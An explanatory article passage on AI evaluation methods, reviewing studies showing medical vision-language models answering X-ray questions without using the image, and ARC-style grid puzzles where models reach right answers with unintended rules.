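Claude doesn't fail this way in every setup. Through the API, with a prompt that explains how to read an E, it scored 98.6% overall and 100% on the upward chart. Wasif and colleagues stress that the chat version scored 25 to 27 points lower, but that holds only when the prompt includes the explanation. Without it, Claude scored higher in the fast chat mode (about 80%) than through the API (50.1%). The operators didn't record the exact model version in every session, so some of these differences could come from model updates.

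### Keeping an answer by ignoring the X-ray

In medicine, researchers often treat stable answers under paraphrase as a sign of reliability. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, show that a model can achieve this stability without using the image. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several wordings, then asked the original question again with no image. Writing f(x, q) for the model's answer to question q about image x, their two conditions are

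> consistent: f(x, q) = f(x, q₁) = … = f(x, qₖ)
> image-reliant: f(x, q) ≠ f(no image, q)

where q₁ to qₖ are the paraphrases. Together the conditions give four categories.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer to every paraphrase** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Different answers to paraphrases** | Fragile | Worst |

They tested two medical models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, before and after training them to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question. The results below are for PadChest, a Spanish X-ray dataset. The last column is the sum of the Dangerous and Worst categories.

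| Model | Answer varies with wording | Dangerous | Same answer without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 81.7% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma, five layers trained | 43.6% | 53.8% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers trained | 23.8% | 60.7% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | 1.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 25.4% | 44.7% | 64.9% |

The original LLaVA-Rad has the most stable answers in the table and almost never changes an answer when the image is removed. Across both models and two datasets, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a correlation of −0.89 between the share of answers that vary with wording and the Dangerous share. They conclude that training for consistency can make models rely less on the image.

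Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. Every Dangerous answer is consistent by definition, so a model whose answers vary on 81.7% of questions can have at most 18.3% in that category. The last column avoids this problem. For MedGemma, it rises from 43% to 79% with training, which supports the paper's conclusion, but for LLaVA-Rad it falls from 99% to 65% with the same training.

The removal test also overstates how often a model ignores the image. A model that read every X-ray perfectly but answered "yes" when given none would have 81% of its answers labeled Dangerous, because "yes" is correct for 81% of the PadChest questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept that their measure is an upper bound. As a check, they replaced each X-ray with five random others. Depending on the model, 78% to 97% of the Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of the Ideal ones.

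The original MedGemma was right on 96.2% of its Dangerous answers but only 6.2% of its Ideal ones. "Ideal" is a poor name for these answers, which are stable and depend on the image but are nearly all wrong. Removing the image flips each of them from yes to no or from no to yes, so MedGemma was right on 93.8% of the Ideal questions without it. The same calculation over all four categories gives an accuracy of about 98% without the image, compared with 42.3% with it. Always answering "yes" would score only 81%, so MedGemma must be able to infer most answers from the wording of the questions. Ignoring the X-ray is therefore the best strategy on this test.

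On MIMIC-CXR, a second dataset with about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the fully trained MedGemma changed its answer with the wording on only 4.1% of questions, and 78.6% of its answers were Dangerous. This test had just 98 questions. Other medical tests show similar patterns. In *PSF-Med* (2026), the larger MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the diagnostic image 84% to 89% of the time. In *SurgCheck* (2026), removing the images lowered a model's score on questions about surgical actions only from 79.4 to 72.6.

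### Swapping the picture so that the answer should change

A missing image is an unusual input, and some models refuse to answer without one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, instead kept the question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. After a same-label swap, the finding in the question is still present or still absent, so the answer should stay. After an opposite-label swap, it should change. Starting from the questions a model got right on the original X-ray, they calculated

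> swap score = share of answers that change after an opposite-label swap − share that change after a same-label swap

| Model | Change, same label | Change, opposite label | Swap score | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 46.6% |
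| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 47.9% |

(Gemma's swap score covers only the questions it answered after both swaps, so it differs slightly from the gap between its two columns.)

LLaVA-Med-7B is a real example of the model that always answers "A", because it answered "yes" to every question. Its accuracy is therefore the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". On a subset of 452 questions where the finding is always present, a language model that received no X-rays scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma.

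Mistral-Small-4 changes its answers about as often when a new X-ray shows the same finding as when it shows the opposite one. The same-label swap therefore shows that these changes have almost nothing to do with the finding. A test that only checked whether answers change with the image would still give the model some credit.

When the correct answer reverses, even Gemma repeats its original answer on nearly half of the questions it first got right. It answered about 1,200 of the 1,852 questions about findings correctly on the original X-ray, an accuracy of about 65%. It answered about 643 correctly on both the original and the opposite-label X-ray, a joint accuracy of about 35%. Flipping a coin would give 50% and 25%. Some X-rays are hard for experts too, and two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%.

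*ModaLens* (2026) reports a more extreme result on other medical images. All 427 image swaps changed the correct answer, but the model changed its answer in only 6.8% of cases. It was therefore right on both images in at most 6.8% of cases, although it was right on 57.9% of the originals.

### Grid puzzles and the rules behind the answers

A swap can show that an answer depends on the content, but not how the model reached it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* reports an experiment in which Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state their rule as well as their answer. Each of the 480 puzzles, taken from ConceptARC, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, digits from 0 to 9 stand for the colours. In the image version,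 the model sees the coloured grids but still answers in digits.

At medium reasoning effort and without tools, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text and 5.6% as images. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60.2% and 5.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66.0% and 4.2%. People working from images solved 73%. o3 did much better on images when it could run Python code, perhaps because it could analyse the picture with image-processing software.

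The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand into three groups: the rule the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that still fits the examples, and an incorrect rule. The table covers the runs with Python. The shares of intended rules in text are calculated from the published breakdown.

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right grid, text | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
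| Right grid, image | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Intended rule, text | 57.3% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| Intended rule, image | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |
| Of right text grids: unintended rule | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% |
| Of right text grids: incorrect rule | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Of wrong image grids: intended rule | 27.6% | 11.2% | 20.1% |

About 27% of o3's right answers in text came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules the researchers couldn't classify. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the rarest colour numbers in order and took the second smallest, which happened to be right. The colours are numbered arbitrarily, so renumbering them could make this method fail without changing the puzzle.

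On images, models often make the opposite mistake, stating the intended rule but producing a wrong grid. From text to images, o3's grid accuracy falls by 46 points, but its rate of intended rules falls by only 17. For Gemini, the drops are 55 and 23 points. Many of the wrong grids had the wrong size or misplaced objects, and such visual errors affected 49% to 77% of the image answers that the researchers could assess. Claude's rate of intended rules, however, falls by 43 points, nearly as much as its accuracy.

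Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate how well a model grasps the intended ideas when problems are given as text, and understate it when they are given as images. Claude was an exception on text, where it stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid.

The rule a model states may also not be the method it used. The rules matched the grids in over 90% of cases, but a model could write a rule to fit an answer it found another way. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times as text, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles, so a shortcut in one run doesn't mean the model would use it again.

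### Newer models

Accuracy on such puzzles has risen sharply since o3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a score above 96% on ARC-AGI-1, the harder benchmark that ConceptARC is modelled on. The evidence on whether newer models rely less on shortcuts is indirect.

In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1 with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The two runs with digits differed by 3.6 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made the model rely on the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder to process than rows of digits. Testing the model on newly written puzzles in both notations would help separate the two explanations.

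*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests whether a model can use a puzzle's rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether examples follow it, create a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about equally on ordinary ARC-AGI-1 answers, but Gemini passed all five tests on 58.2% of the puzzles and Claude on 37.6%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

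Much of this drop comes from requiring five successes. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given one typical test five times. So most of these failures would have appeared even if the kind of question had stayed the same.

They also report that when a model had written a correct program but made a mistake in another test, the mistake agreed with the program 21.1% of the time. This rate is low nearly by definition, because a mistake contradicts the correct answers that a correct program gives. It would be more informative to report how often models make such mistakes after writing a correct program.

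A constant answer can also outscore a model on the judging test. To pass a puzzle, a model must classify all five examples correctly, and most of them break the rule. Answering "invalid" every time would pass 16.0% of the new puzzles, while MiniMax M2.5 passed 14.0%.

An unintended method can still be reliable. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 pictured mazes. Models typically copied the maze into a text grid and searched it step by step. The test was designed to measure visual planning, which this method doesn't use, but the resulting paths are correct. The method fails more often when the maze is large or the model copies it incorrectly. GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of 10 mazes on the largest grids, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of mazes from images but 90% when it received the correct text grid.

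Testing one rule on several inputs is a direct way to check whether a method works consistently. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new text-only puzzles, with ten test grids for each rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the grids correctly. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2% of the rules, but all ten for only 23.2%. A benchmark with a single test grid per rule would give the model full credit for many puzzles it solved only in part.
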